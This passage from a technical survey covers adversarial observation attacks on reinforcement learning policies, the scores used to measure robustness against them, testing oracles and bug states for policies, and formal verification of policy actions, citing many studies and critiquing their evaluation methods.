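They illustrate it with a one-step task. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim earns 1 on average if it sees the true state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 twice as often as state 2 and can notice the reversal over many episodes. The illusory attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The victim then earns 1/6 on average but still sees state 1 in a third of episodes, as it would without an attack.

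In larger control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained such attacks with a penalty for detectability, whose weight rises whenever the attack exceeds its limit. These attacks were much harder to detect with automated detectors than earlier attacks, and a small study suggested the same for human participants. According to the SHIFT paper, the method does not scale to images.

The one-step task also shows how the evidence standard depends on the chance of an attack. Its values are consistent with rewards of 2 for the correct action in state 1, 0.5 for the correct action in state 2, and 0 for a mistake. A victim that ignores its observation and always takes the action for state 1 earns 2/3 on average, with or without the attacker. If the illusory attack occurs with probability q, a victim that trusts its observation earns 1 − 5q/6 on average. Trusting the observation is better when q is below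 40%, even though it leads to the wrong action in two thirds of the attacked episodes. The victim cannot estimate q from its observations, because they have the same distribution with or without the attack, so it needs another source of information, such as a check of the camera.

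## Measuring robustness without correct actions

To compare the robustness of two trained policies, researchers need a score based on a definition of a wrong action. Image classifiers are usually scored by the share of attacked images they still label correctly. For policies, each definition of a wrong action leads to a different score, and these scores can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

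### Six scores

In the table, aₜ is the action policy π takes in the true state sₜ under attack ν, and J(π, ν) is the policy's expected return under that attack.

| Score | Formula | What one needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-change rate | share of steps with π(ν(sₜ)) ≠ π(sₜ) | the policy and both observations | whether the new action is worse |
| Value loss per step | average of V-pi(sₜ) − Q-pi(sₜ, aₜ) | an accurate Q-pi, even in unusual states | harm that the reward leaves out |
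| Return under a named attack | J(π, ν) | the reward and a simulator | stronger attacks |
| Lowest return over a set N of attacks | min over ν in N of J(π, ν) | many attackers, each trained or tuned | attacks outside N |
| Constraint cost | V_c(π under ν), compared with the limit κ | a cost for each forbidden event | harms without a cost |
| Goal rate | share of attacked episodes that reach the attacker's goal | the goal and a test for it | other goals, and damage on the way |

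With an exact Q-pi, the value losses along attacked runs add up to the lost return, as shown earlier. The second score then mainly helps to locate the damage. Clean runs are easier to collect, but measuring the losses there is not enough. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves that

lost return ≤ L/(1−γ) + [2γ·A_max/(1−γ)²] · D

L is the average loss that the attacked actions would cause in the states of clean runs, A_max is the largest difference between Q-pi and V-pi, and D is the average total variation distance between the clean and attacked action distributions. The second term accounts for the unfamiliar states that an attack leads the agent into. At γ = 0.99, its coefficient is 19,800 times A_max, so the formula is more useful for designing a training penalty than for scoring a policy.

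The goal rate should be compared with the rate in runs without an attack. If the cart uses the right-hand passage, where the thief is waiting, in 30% of ordinary runs and 35% of attacked ones, the attack has raised the rate by only five percentage points.

### Two agents in opposite orders

Suppose two agents each get a return of 100 when not attacked. Episodes last 100 steps, and an attacker who tries to change as many actions as possible alters every observation. Agent X changes its action in 40% of the steps, always between nearly equal actions, and its return falls to 98. Agent Y changes its action in only 2% of the steps, but all of these are critical, and its return falls to 20. Each change lowers X's return by 0.05 on average and Y's by 40.

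These facts determine the first three scores. The other three depend on further facts, which the table adds. A second attacker, who aims for low-valued actions, lowers X to 15 and Y to 18. Four of X's forty changes send it across the walkway for people, at a cost of 1 each, while Y's mistakes only make it miss deliveries. X's frequent switches between left and right also let the thief steer it into the right-hand passage, which neither agent enters without an attack.

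| Score | X | Y | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-change rate | 40% | 2% | Y |
| Value loss per step | 0.02 | 0.8 | X |
| Return under the first attack | 98 | 20 | X |
| Lowest return over both attacks | 15 | 18 | Y |
| Constraint cost | 4 | 0 | Y |
| Thief's goal rate | 70% | 5% | Y |

If the facts were different, the last three rows could just as well favour X. The first row would still favour Y, and an operator who relied on that row would choose an agent that loses 80% of its return to the first attacker. The Freeway comparison of SHIFT-O with a one-degree rotation was a milder case, in which the attack that changed fewer actions did more damage.

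### Lost return under simple image changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, scores policies by lost return and questions which image changes the tests should include. A rule ξ for altering observations is a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if it meets two conditions:

distance(s, s + ξ(s)) ≤ ε in every state s

return when the policy observes s + ξ(s) < δ · return when it observes s

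The distance compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures, which approximates human judgments of similarity better than counting pixel changes does. The second condition makes sense only if the clean return is positive. With a clean return of −10 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is −5, and an alteration that did nothing at all would meet it. The experiments avoid this problem with another measure:

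impact = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the policy has collapsed completely.

Korkmaz tested policies trained with double DQN on five Atari games, with ten runs per setting. The simple changes, which needed no access to the policy's network, included rotations of 1.4 to 5 degrees, shifts of one or two pixels, and a blur that replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. Korkmaz compared these changes with a perturbation optimized with Carlini and Wagner's method.

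| Change | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong | Riverraid | Time Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized perturbation | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
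| Change of perspective | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The simple changes did about as much damage as the optimized perturbation, and often looked more like the original. The change of perspective had a smaller perceptual distance from the original than the optimized perturbation did in all five games. In Bank Heist and Pong, nearly every change ruined the policy's performance, so we can't use those games to rank the changes. In Time Pilot, the differences are smaller than the standard errors. Only James Bond shows a large gap, and the optimized result there has a standard error of 0.23.

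Stronger attacks than the optimized perturbation were also available. The optimization searches for the smallest image change that alters the agent's top action, which tends to produce mistakes that lose little return. The experiment shows that a slight rotation can match this kind of attack, but not that it can match an attacker trained to minimize return.

Korkmaz then compared ordinary policies with two kinds trained to resist small perturbations. One used Zhang and colleagues' penalty on action changes, and the other used RADIAL, which computes bounds on how far a perturbation can move the network's outputs. At the settings in the table above, most image changes ruined the performance of all three kinds of policy in Bank Heist and Pong. The clearest exception was blur in Bank Heist, which had an impact of 0.003 on the policy trained with the penalty and 0.98 on the ordinary one.

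Korkmaz stresses the results of varying the strength of the changes. Over wide ranges of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, the adversarially trained policies lost more performance than the ordinary ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made an adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary one. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, even the smallest of these shifts exceeds the 1/255 at which Zhang and colleagues had tested their Atari policies. Their results therefore remain valid, but they covered too narrow a set of changes to support a general claim of robustness. The blur result is equally strong evidence against the claim that adversarial training always makes policies more fragile.

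A follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), looks for the cause in the network. For each state, the method computes the direction of change in the image that most quickly reduces the lead of the policy's usual action over the alternatives, then extracts the main direction shared by many states. In four Atari games, adversarially trained policies still had such directions, but in different parts of the screen than policies with standard training. In Road Runner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more from one moment to the next.

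The method measures how easily the action changes, not what a change costs, so a spike in sensitivity may be harmless.

### Ratios that flatter weak agents

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) describes robustness tests in the field as fragmented and offers a common software library. Its main score is the average return over several perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without perturbation. A score of 1 means the attack did not reduce the return on average.

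Dividing by the clean return favours agents that perform poorly even without an attack. An agent that earned 10 with or without an attack would score 1 and rank above agent X, which scores 0.98. In a simulated moon landing, a PPO agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under three attacks. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not genuine robustness. The agent played at a nearly random level, and small perturbations sometimes helped it by accident. Its performance collapsed under larger perturbations, but averaging over perturbation sizes hides this.

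On a highway task, another PPO agent scored 1.000 in all 21 combinations of three attacks with six defences or none. Two of those defences alter observations so heavily that they cut the score of a different agent on the same road to below 0.33. A policy that takes the same action whatever it sees would produce the same scores as the PPO agent. Testing such a policy would show whether a score of 1 is evidence of robustness.

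The library also computes each attack against the undefended policy and applies the defence afterwards. One defence averages the last three observations, and it raised the score of a moon-landing agent from 0.59 to 0.75 under projected gradient descent. But an attacker who knew about the averaging could push the observation in the same direction for three steps, and the average would then contain the full perturbation. The gain applies only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

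### Attackers tuned to each policy

Papers on robust training for simulated robots mostly adapt the attacker to the policy. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) tune the learned attacks for each policy. They report each policy's return under eight attacks and the lowest of the eight. Their results also show that attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. They trained the learned adversary of 2021 with two algorithms, PPO and SAC. Against a Walker policy with the action-change penalty, the SAC version was stronger, leaving a return of 293 compared with 4,101 for the PPO version. Against an ordinary Hopper policy, the PPO version was stronger, leaving a return of 871 compared with 2,828 for the SAC version.

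In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) examined the attackers' training settings more systematically. They tried 432 settings of the director-and-actor attack against six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5% for each. Settings copied from a paper on one defence may therefore produce a weak attack on another and make that defence look robust. They tested each policy against 2,328 attackers from three families, whereas earlier papers had used 30, 50 or 216.

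The lowest returns were often far below what a single family of attacks would have suggested. One Walker policy kept a return of 4,701 under the learned adversary but only 1,624 under the older robust Sarsa attack. A HalfCheetah policy trained with WocaR-RL, a method that estimates worst-case values during training, fell from 5,666 to −89, but Andam and colleagues had removed the action-change penalty that normally accompanies the method. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports a lowest return of 4,397 with the penalty restored.

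Testing against so many attackers also requires a way to combine the results. Andam and colleagues give an example with five agents in which both the mean and the median over attackers favour an agent that fails catastrophically against a few of them. They recommend using the minimum, or the average return over the worst fraction α of attackers, known as the conditional value at risk. The choice of α can change which method ranks higher. On Walker, their method beat the action-change penalty when α was at most 0.02 and lost to it at higher values.

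These comparisons omit constraint costs and goal rates. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, likewise finds that the field has no unified evaluation standard and that most tests focus on performance and neglect safety constraints.

### Seeds, episodes and selection

The word "seed" has two meanings in these papers. A training seed determines the network's initial weights and the randomness in its training experience, so a new one produces a new policy. An evaluation seed only changes the episodes on which an existing policy is tested. Testing one policy with twenty evaluation seeds therefore does not show whether the training method would work a second time.

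Current papers use few training seeds. Andam and colleagues use three, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), another library, uses five by default. *CRAX* (2026) ran 20 seeds on each of eight safe-control tasks. Going from two seeds to five cut the confidence interval to about a quarter of its width on average, and further seeds helped less on most tasks. Three seeds can also understate the variation between runs. On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to be similar. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2021 analysis found that comparing five-run averages on an Atari benchmark made a useless change look helpful more than half the time.

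Worst-case scores can vary more between training seeds than averages do. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports average success rates under attack of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6% for three seeds. In the worst test condition, the same policies succeeded in 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% of cases. The gradient attack is restarted from five random points and the lowest success rate is kept, because a single start can miss the worst perturbation.

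Taking the lowest of many averages also biases the result downward. Suppose that agent X would earn 98 on average under each of 100 attacks, with a standard deviation of 20 between episodes. If the tester runs 20 episodes per attack, as Nakanishi and colleagues do, the lowest average will be about 87 by chance alone. With 1,000 episodes per attack, as Andam and colleagues use, it will be about 96. Running the apparently strongest attack again and using only the new episodes to calculate its average removes this bias.

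Andam and colleagues summarize those 1,000 episodes by the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. This keeps outliers from distorting a comparison, but it can also remove the failures that matter. If an attack makes the cart crash and earn 0 in one run out of five, and the other runs earn 10, the ordinary mean is 8 but the interquartile mean is 10, the same as for a cart that never crashes.

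They also choose which training settings to report based on performance against the full set of attackers, then publish results against that same set. This favours policies that happen to do well against those particular attackers. *RobustRLlib* avoids part of the problem by freezing the final version of nearly every policy before testing it.

### A minimal protocol

Each of these failures suggests something that a robustness report should contain:

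1. The perturbation set, and what the attacker knows about the policy and its defence.
2. The clean return in its original units, next to the return of a policy that ignores its observations.
3. The return under several kinds of attack, including one that plans over the whole episode, with each attacker tuned against the complete agent and its defence.
4. Results at several perturbation sizes and, for camera images, under simple changes such as rotation and brightness.
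5. The lowest return, measured again on fresh episodes, and the share of episodes that end in failure.
6. Constraint costs, early endings and goal rates where they apply, with and without the attack.
7. Separate results for at least five training seeds, with all settings fixed before the final attacks.

The action-change rate is a useful addition if the report also gives the value lost per change. Agent X has a rate of 40% and loses 0.05 per change, while agent Y has a rate of 2% and loses 40 per change. Together, these figures show that Y is not the safer choice under that attack, despite its lower rate.

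The third item takes the most computation. Running all 2,328 attackers took about 1,382 processor-hours per method and task, even with small networks and no images. A smaller sample may be enough for many purposes. Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 random robust Sarsa settings instead of searching the full grid of 432. The random samples never produced a stronger attack than the full search, but the larger ones came close.

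## Testing a policy when the right action is unknown

Engineers also test policies without an attacker, by starting them in many different states and looking for failures. Each test needs a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether the behaviour counts as a failure. Anyone can check that a sorting program has put a list in order, but to check that a program has found the shortest route through a city, the tester would have to know the shortest route already. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also affects policies, because testers often can't specify exactly what a policy should do.

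Counting every crash as a fault can overstate a policy's faults, because the policy may have had no way to avoid some of them. If a tester starts the warehouse cart at full speed just in front of an obstacle, every policy crashes. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), Eniser, Gros and colleagues tested a well-trained policy for landing a simulated spacecraft. They searched for safe landings from the states where it had failed, and concluded that at least half of the failures were unavoidable.

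### Bug states

Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, hold a failure against a policy only if another policy would have done better. They call s a bug state if

V-pi(s) ≠ V*(s)

where V-pi(s) is the value that the tested policy achieves from s and V*(s) is the best value that any policy can achieve. The difference measures the size of the bug. The cart's victim has a value of 3 in the right-hand passage, where the best value is 10, so the passage is a bug state with a gap of 7. When a crash is unavoidable, both values are 0 and the state is not a bug state.

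The tester chooses what V measures, and it need not be the training return. For example, a learned driving policy has to avoid collisions, but few people expect it to find the fastest possible route, so the tester can set V to 1 for a run without a collision and to 0 otherwise. A bug state is then a state from which the policy collides but another policy would not.

The policy's action in a bug state may be optimal, because the mistake can come later. Steinmetz and colleagues considered a narrower definition, under which a state is a bug only if no optimal policy would take the same action there. They rejected it because a policy could then have no bugs and still fail. For example, an agent in the undiscounted row of three cells could take an optimal action at every step and never reach the exit that gives the reward.

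### Finding a better plan

Recognizing every bug state is at least as hard as planning. If a policy never moves, its starting state is a bug state exactly when some plan reaches the goal, so a complete oracle would have to determine whether a plan exists. If a policy reaches the goal at a cost of 12, the oracle has to determine whether any plan has a lower cost, which takes an optimal planner. But people mostly train policies for tasks where such planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore look for partial oracles, which confirm some bug states and leave the others undecided.

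Planning researchers have many quick ways to bound h*(s), the lowest cost of any plan from s. Suppose that the policy's plan costs 12 and a lower bound shows that no plan costs less than 8. This doesn't prove a bug, because the best plan may also cost 12. An upper bound is more useful. If someone finds a plan that costs 11, the policy's plan is at least 1 too expensive. With H(s) for the upper bound and C(s) for the cost of the policy's own plan,

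if H(s) < C(s), then C(s) − h*(s) ≥ C(s) − H(s) > 0

A lower bound can only show that the policy has no bug in a state, which it does when it equals the policy's cost. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that comparing the bounds for two states confirms no additional bugs, because whenever such a comparison confirms a bug, the upper bound for the tested state is already below the policy's cost. A tester who has only bounds therefore has to find a better plan than the policy's to confirm a bug.

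They tried several ways of doing so:

- A program called Aras takes the policy's plan and searches for a cheaper variant.
- A lookahead search tries every sequence of up to two actions and lets the policy continue from there.
- If every action can be undone, every state has a plan, so any failure to reach the goal is a bug.

The tested policies were ASNets, neural networks designed for planning tasks. Actions can be undone in both Transport, where vehicles deliver packages, and VisitAll, where an agent has to visit every cell of a grid, so every failure of the policy in these tasks was a bug. The lookahead confirmed 98% of the failures in Transport but only 20% in VisitAll. For plans that reached the goal but were suboptimal, the best method also depended on the task. Aras confirmed bugs in 90% of the states in Gripper, compared with 15% for the lookahead, but in Satellite the lookahead confirmed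 them in 71% of the states and Aras in 37%.

Someone testing an attack often already has a better plan, namely what the policy does on clean images. If the cart completes its run from some state on clean images but crashes from the same state under attack, the crash was avoidable, though perhaps not by a policy that sees only the altered images. If chance plays a part, the tester has to compare failure rates over many runs.

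### Comparing a state with an easier one

Metamorphic testing, which software engineers introduced in 1998, checks whether two answers are consistent when neither is known to be correct. For example, closing a road can't shorten the shortest route through a city. If a route-planning program returns a 10 km route with all roads open and a valid 9 km route after one closes, the first answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the shortest route.

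Eniser and colleagues apply this idea to policies by comparing a state s with an easier state t. They say that t relaxes s if, for every policy for s, there is a policy for t that succeeds under the same random events whenever the policy for s does. On a road, for example, t might be s with one car removed, since the driver can take the same actions and has one fewer car to hit.

Let P(s) be the probability that the tested policy fails from s, and P*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. Since t is easier, P*(t) ≤ P*(s). If the policy nevertheless fails more often from t than from s, then

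P(t) > P(s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

so some other policy would fail less often from t, and t is a bug state. The tester never needs to know P* or find the better policy. Failing more often from the harder state proves nothing, because that may be unavoidable.

The two states should differ only slightly. A competent policy is unlikely to fail from a state that is far easier than one it can handle, so comparing two such states would rarely reveal a failure.

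Estimating failure probabilities takes many runs, so Eniser and colleagues also use a quicker test that holds the random events fixed. They report a seed-bug if the policy fails from t but succeeds from s under the same events. This proves that the failure was avoidable in that run, but not that the policy made a bad decision. Suppose passing a shelf on the left ends in a crash in 1% of runs and passing on the right in 2%. In a run where a box falls on the left, going right would usually have avoided the crash, although left was the better choice.

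They tested the method on three games:

- In Highway, a car drives along a two-lane road. Removing a car ahead makes the state easier.
- In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on its legs. Lowering the ground gives it more time.
- In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain. Smoothing the terrain makes walking easier.

Highway was the only environment simple enough for all the bugs to be computed exactly. In 24 hours of testing, the quick test found an average of 71.2 of the 79.8 seed-bugs among the test states. One kind of action-change test, which requires the policy to take the same action in both states, found only 40.3. The quick test also found 59.1 seed-bugs in Lunar Lander and 13.3 in Bipedal Walker.

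The slower test, based on failure probabilities, reported 553.2 bug states in Highway, compared with 588.7 from the exact calculation. Some of the test's reports may be false, even though the totals are close. Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and compared each test state with up to 500 harder ones. Suppose the policy fails in 10 of 50 runs from the test state, and the harder states add a car too far away to matter. If the true failure probability is 20% from all these states, the policy has a 44% chance of failing fewer than 10 times from each harder state. After a few comparisons, the test will probably report a bug even if no policy could do better. Requiring a statistically significant difference, corrected for the number of comparisons, would prevent this.

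### Measuring how much easier a state is

The games needed relations designed by hand. In 2023, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, showed how to compute them automatically for planning tasks without random events. They use a dominance function D(s, t), a number that satisfies

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

If D(s, t) is 2, the minimum plan cost from t is at least 2 lower than from s. To compute D, a program divides the variables that describe the task into groups, finds a bound for each group, and adds up the bounds. The program needs an exact description of the task, which is available for a planning problem but not for driving a car from camera images.

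With C(s) and C(t) for the costs of the policy's plans, the criterion is that t is a bug state if

C(s) − C(t) < D(s, t)

The proof combines this with the definition of D, which gives

C(s) − C(t) < h*(s) − h*(t)

and rearranging yields

C(t) − h*(t) > C(s) − h*(s) ≥ 0

The last step holds because no plan costs less than the cheapest one. The policy's plan from t is therefore more expensive than necessary.

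For example, suppose D(s, t) is 2 and the policy's plans cost 10 from s and 9 from t. An optimal plan from s costs at most 10, so an optimal plan from t costs at most 8, and the policy's plan from t costs at least 1 more than that optimal plan. The comparison of Eniser and colleagues would not detect this, because the policy still does better from t, the easier state, though by 1 rather than at least 2.

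The test also works when t is the harder state, provided that the extra difficulty is limited. If D(s, t) is −2, the minimum plan cost from t is at most 2 higher than from s. If the policy's plans cost 10 from s and 13 from t, the minimum from t is therefore at most 12, and the policy's plan from t is at least 1 above the minimum.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Steinmetz and colleagues, which covers separate bounds for each state. The dominance function adds information about the difference between two states, which turns the policy's plan from s into a new upper bound for t. The tester then knows that a better plan from t exists, even though the tester hasn't seen it.

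Eisenhut and colleagues use the function in two ways. The simpler method changes one variable of the test state at a time and compares the state with up to ten altered versions. The other method stores an upper bound u for every state encountered during testing and updates the bounds with

u(t) ≤ u(s) − D(s, t)

An efficient plan found for one state can reveal bugs in many others, including states tested earlier. The upper bounds can come from the policy's own runs or from a search.

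The table gives the percentage of test states that each method confirmed as bugs. The policies and tasks come from Steinmetz and colleagues. "Plan improvement" means Aras, or a fast planner if the policy found no plan. The short search examines up to 1,000 states, or up to 100 in the last column.

| Task | Optimal planner | Plan improvement | Ten altered states | Shared bounds | Shared bounds and short search | All three combined: bounds, search, improvement |
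|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 83.8 | 84.1 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 53.0 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 58.1 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 34.4 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 |

Comparisons alone worked nearly as well as an optimal planner in Satellite but found little in Storage. Their main advantage is speed. In six of the nine kinds of task studied, some search method eventually found clearly more bugs than shared bounds with a short search, but in three of those six it took over half an hour to catch up. The optimal planner misses some bugs because it is limited to 30 minutes per state.

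### From a bug state to a faulty decision

Finding bug states is not enough to repair a policy, because an engineer also needs to know which decision was wrong. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* with a car that accelerates into a wall. Every earlier state from which another policy would have avoided the wall is a bug state, perhaps including the one where the car turned a corner 27 steps before.

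One approach applies to tasks in which an action can have several outcomes and certain states count as failures. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there, whatever outcomes its actions have. The tested policy's action in a safe state is a fault if it can lead to an unsafe state.

A policy that starts in a safe state and never commits a fault can't fail, because each of its actions leads only to other safe states. Any run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure therefore contains at least one fault, and it may contain several if chance returns the agent to a safe state between mistakes. This means safety can be tested by judging single decisions. That isn't enough when the agent has to reach a goal, because it can choose an optimal action every time and never get there.

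In the cart example, driving straight at the obstacle is a fault, but turning right is not, because a competent driver can still finish the run from the right-hand passage. If the victim turns right and then crashes, the fault is a later decision in the passage. The loss measured with Q* also occurs at that later decision, whereas the loss measured with Q-pi occurs at the turn.

The test procedure has three stages:

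1. Run the policy repeatedly, choosing random outcomes that bring it closer to failure, until it fails.
2. Search from the states along the failed run for a policy that is certain to avoid failure. States where one exists are bug states.
3. Work backwards along the run to find each action that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, reusing earlier search results.

The tasks included stacking blocks, sliding puzzles, and driving a truck that must not pass either end of a road. The best search method settled most states in a fraction of a second and found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost all of those runs had exactly one. Proving a fault takes more work than proving a bug, because it requires showing that the action can lead to a state from which no policy is certain to avoid failure.

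Jain and colleagues also grade bugs by how much the policy would have to change. A bug is an r-bug if some safe policy differs from the tested one in at most r decisions in any run. If r is 1, changing at most one decision per run is enough, so the bug may be easier to repair than one that requires a different way of driving.

The definition depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities, so it can't distinguish small risks from large ones. If braking is safe, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an unavoidable crash is a fault. But suppose a slippery floor makes steering round an obstacle fail in 1% of runs, while going straight always fails. No policy is certain to avoid failure, so the state isn't safe and going straight doesn't count as a fault. Comparing failure probabilities, as Eniser and colleagues do, would show that going straight is worse.

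### Fuzzers and reusable tests

A fuzzer generates many test cases by randomly changing earlier ones. MDPFuzz, published in 2022, does this with a policy's starting states. It favours states where a small change greatly affects the reward, and runs that differ from those already seen.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found errors in the original MDPFuzz code, rewrote the program and tested it on seven tasks. MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing in six of them. But a simpler version that ignored novelty always found at least as many failures as the full version, and 175% more on a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. In most tasks, the full version spent more time calculating novelty than running the policy.

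Some of the failures counted in these results may not be bugs in the policy. The oracle reports a fault whenever a lander crashes or a pole tips beyond a set angle, without checking whether another policy could have prevented it. This is adequate when the failure is always avoidable, as when an empty taxi tries to drop off a passenger. In other cases, a fuzzer that keeps changes that lower the reward may come to favour starting states from which no policy could succeed. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method finds the most avoidable failures.

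In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run a set of policies on each test to exclude impossible ones. They keep a test only if at least one policy passes, and prefer tests that most of the others fail. They also sort tests by the behaviour they produce, to avoid filling the suite with versions of the same problem. Each test fixes the random events, so if one policy passes, the others' failures were avoidable in that run. As with a seed-bug, this doesn't prove that their decisions were bad in general.

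In four simplified Atari games, MDPFuzz collected failures of one strong policy. Depending on the game, 38% to 89% of the tests selected from these failures were passed by at least one of 15 policies. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining tests are impossible, although a policy outside this set might pass some of them. Their criterion is also short-sighted, because a policy passes if it survives the first ten steps, even if it has no way to survive the eleventh.

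### Rules about states and actions

Metamorphic relations can also concern single actions. If an agent in Pac-Man avoids walking north into a wall, it should avoid walking east into one. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, build on this kind of symmetry:

1. They extract rules from the policy's behaviour, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".
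2. They use symmetries supplied by a person to extend each rule to other directions, or to other vehicles on a road.
3. They run the policy with the extended rules enforced, and report a weakness if its average reward rises significantly.

The symmetry only suggests a rule, and the policy was wrong to break it only if following it earns more reward. If the rules raise the average reward, the guided agent is the better policy that the definition of a bug state requires. However, this result doesn't identify a particular bug state, because the average covers whole episodes.

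Across six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, between 5% and 16% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness on average. Random rules did better in three of the driving tasks. The significance threshold was 0.05, so a few percent of rule sets with no effect would also pass by chance, and nearly all of the 5% in one driving task may be such false positives. The Pac-Man results are more convincing. On one level, enforcing several successful rule sets together raised the average reward from 1,591 to 2,014, whereas training the policy for twice as long gave 1,552.

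### Unsound relations

A metamorphic test proves a bug only if the supposedly easier state really is easier. *Gimitest*, an open-source tool for running many kinds of tests on policies, can change the environment before or after each step and record what happens. The user has to supply the oracle, which is the rule for deciding whether the policy failed, and make sure that any state it treats as easier is in fact easier.

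Gross and colleagues demonstrated metamorphic testing on a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, treating a smaller initial angle as easier. They found over 100 cases in which the policy succeeded from the larger angle but failed from the smaller one. A smaller angle isn't always easier, though, if the pole is already moving. For example, a pole that leans left and swings to the right may come to rest upright, while one that starts upright with the same speed falls to the right.

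The reported bugs may still be real. Under Eniser and colleagues' definition, if a task has no random events, any state from which success is possible counts as a relaxation of every other state. A reported bug is therefore real if some policy could have balanced the pole from the smaller angle. A tester could search for such a policy in each of a sample of the reported cases.

### Harmless bugs and undetected faults

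A policy can have many bug states without being dangerous. In the tests of Steinmetz and colleagues, the Gripper policy reached the goal from every test state, yet Aras found a shorter plan for 90% of them. In these bug states, the robot would only have made some unnecessary movements. A needless swerve on open floor is likewise a bug, but its size is 0.1, compared with 10 for driving into an avoidable obstacle. Eisenhut and colleagues note that their method gives a lower bound on the size of each bug, which a tester could use to look for the largest ones first.

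The opposite error is to trust a policy because the tests found nothing. A policy that crashes the cart from every state never does worse from an easier state than from a harder one, so comparing its results across states reveals no bugs. If all the policies being compared share a weakness, a solvable test will look impossible. Even an oracle that recognized every bug state would check only the states the tester gave it, so the policy could still fail in others.

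## What formal verification can prove about a policy's actions

Unlike testing, formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a given set, which may be infinite. A program called a verifier searches for the proof, and the property must be written as an exact formula. For an image classifier, the formula states that the network outputs the true label for every permitted version of the picture. A policy's inputs have no true labels, so someone must first specify which actions are wrong.

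*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the usual form of the verification problem for a single decision. The user supplies the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs that must not occur, and the verifier searches for an x in X with f(x) in Y. In the survey's example, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must never drive forward, whatever the sensor noise within some bound. Even this property is easy to misstate. The survey's formula for Y, max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, describes the outputs where a turn scores higher than driving forward, which are the safe outputs rather than the unsafe ones. A verifier using this formula would report a violation whenever the robot turned away from the obstacle.

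### Four properties

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Action stability | π(ŝ) = π(s) for all ŝ in B(s) |
| No forbidden action | π(ŝ) ∉ F(s) for all ŝ in B(s) |
| Bounded loss | max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≤ δ for all ŝ in B(s) |
| Safe closed loop | sₜ ∉ U for all steps t ≤ T, all starting states and all permitted observations |

F(s) is the set of actions forbidden in state s, δ is the largest acceptable loss, and U is the set of unsafe states. A variant of the last property requires the return to stay above a bound.

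The first three properties each apply to a single decision and differ only in the actions they exclude. Stability excludes every action except the policy's usual one, and bounded loss excludes every action whose loss exceeds δ.

In a continuous task, action stability cannot hold in every state unless the policy ignores its observations. If a cart passes an obstacle on the left from some positions and on the right from others, its action must switch somewhere between them, and in every state within ε of that point a permitted observation changes the action. Requiring stability is reasonable where a single action is optimal for the true state and for every observation in B(s), which Li and colleagues argue is typically the case. But at the obstacle, a policy that harmlessly changes from left to right violates the requirement, while one that drives straight ahead on every permitted image satisfies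 it.

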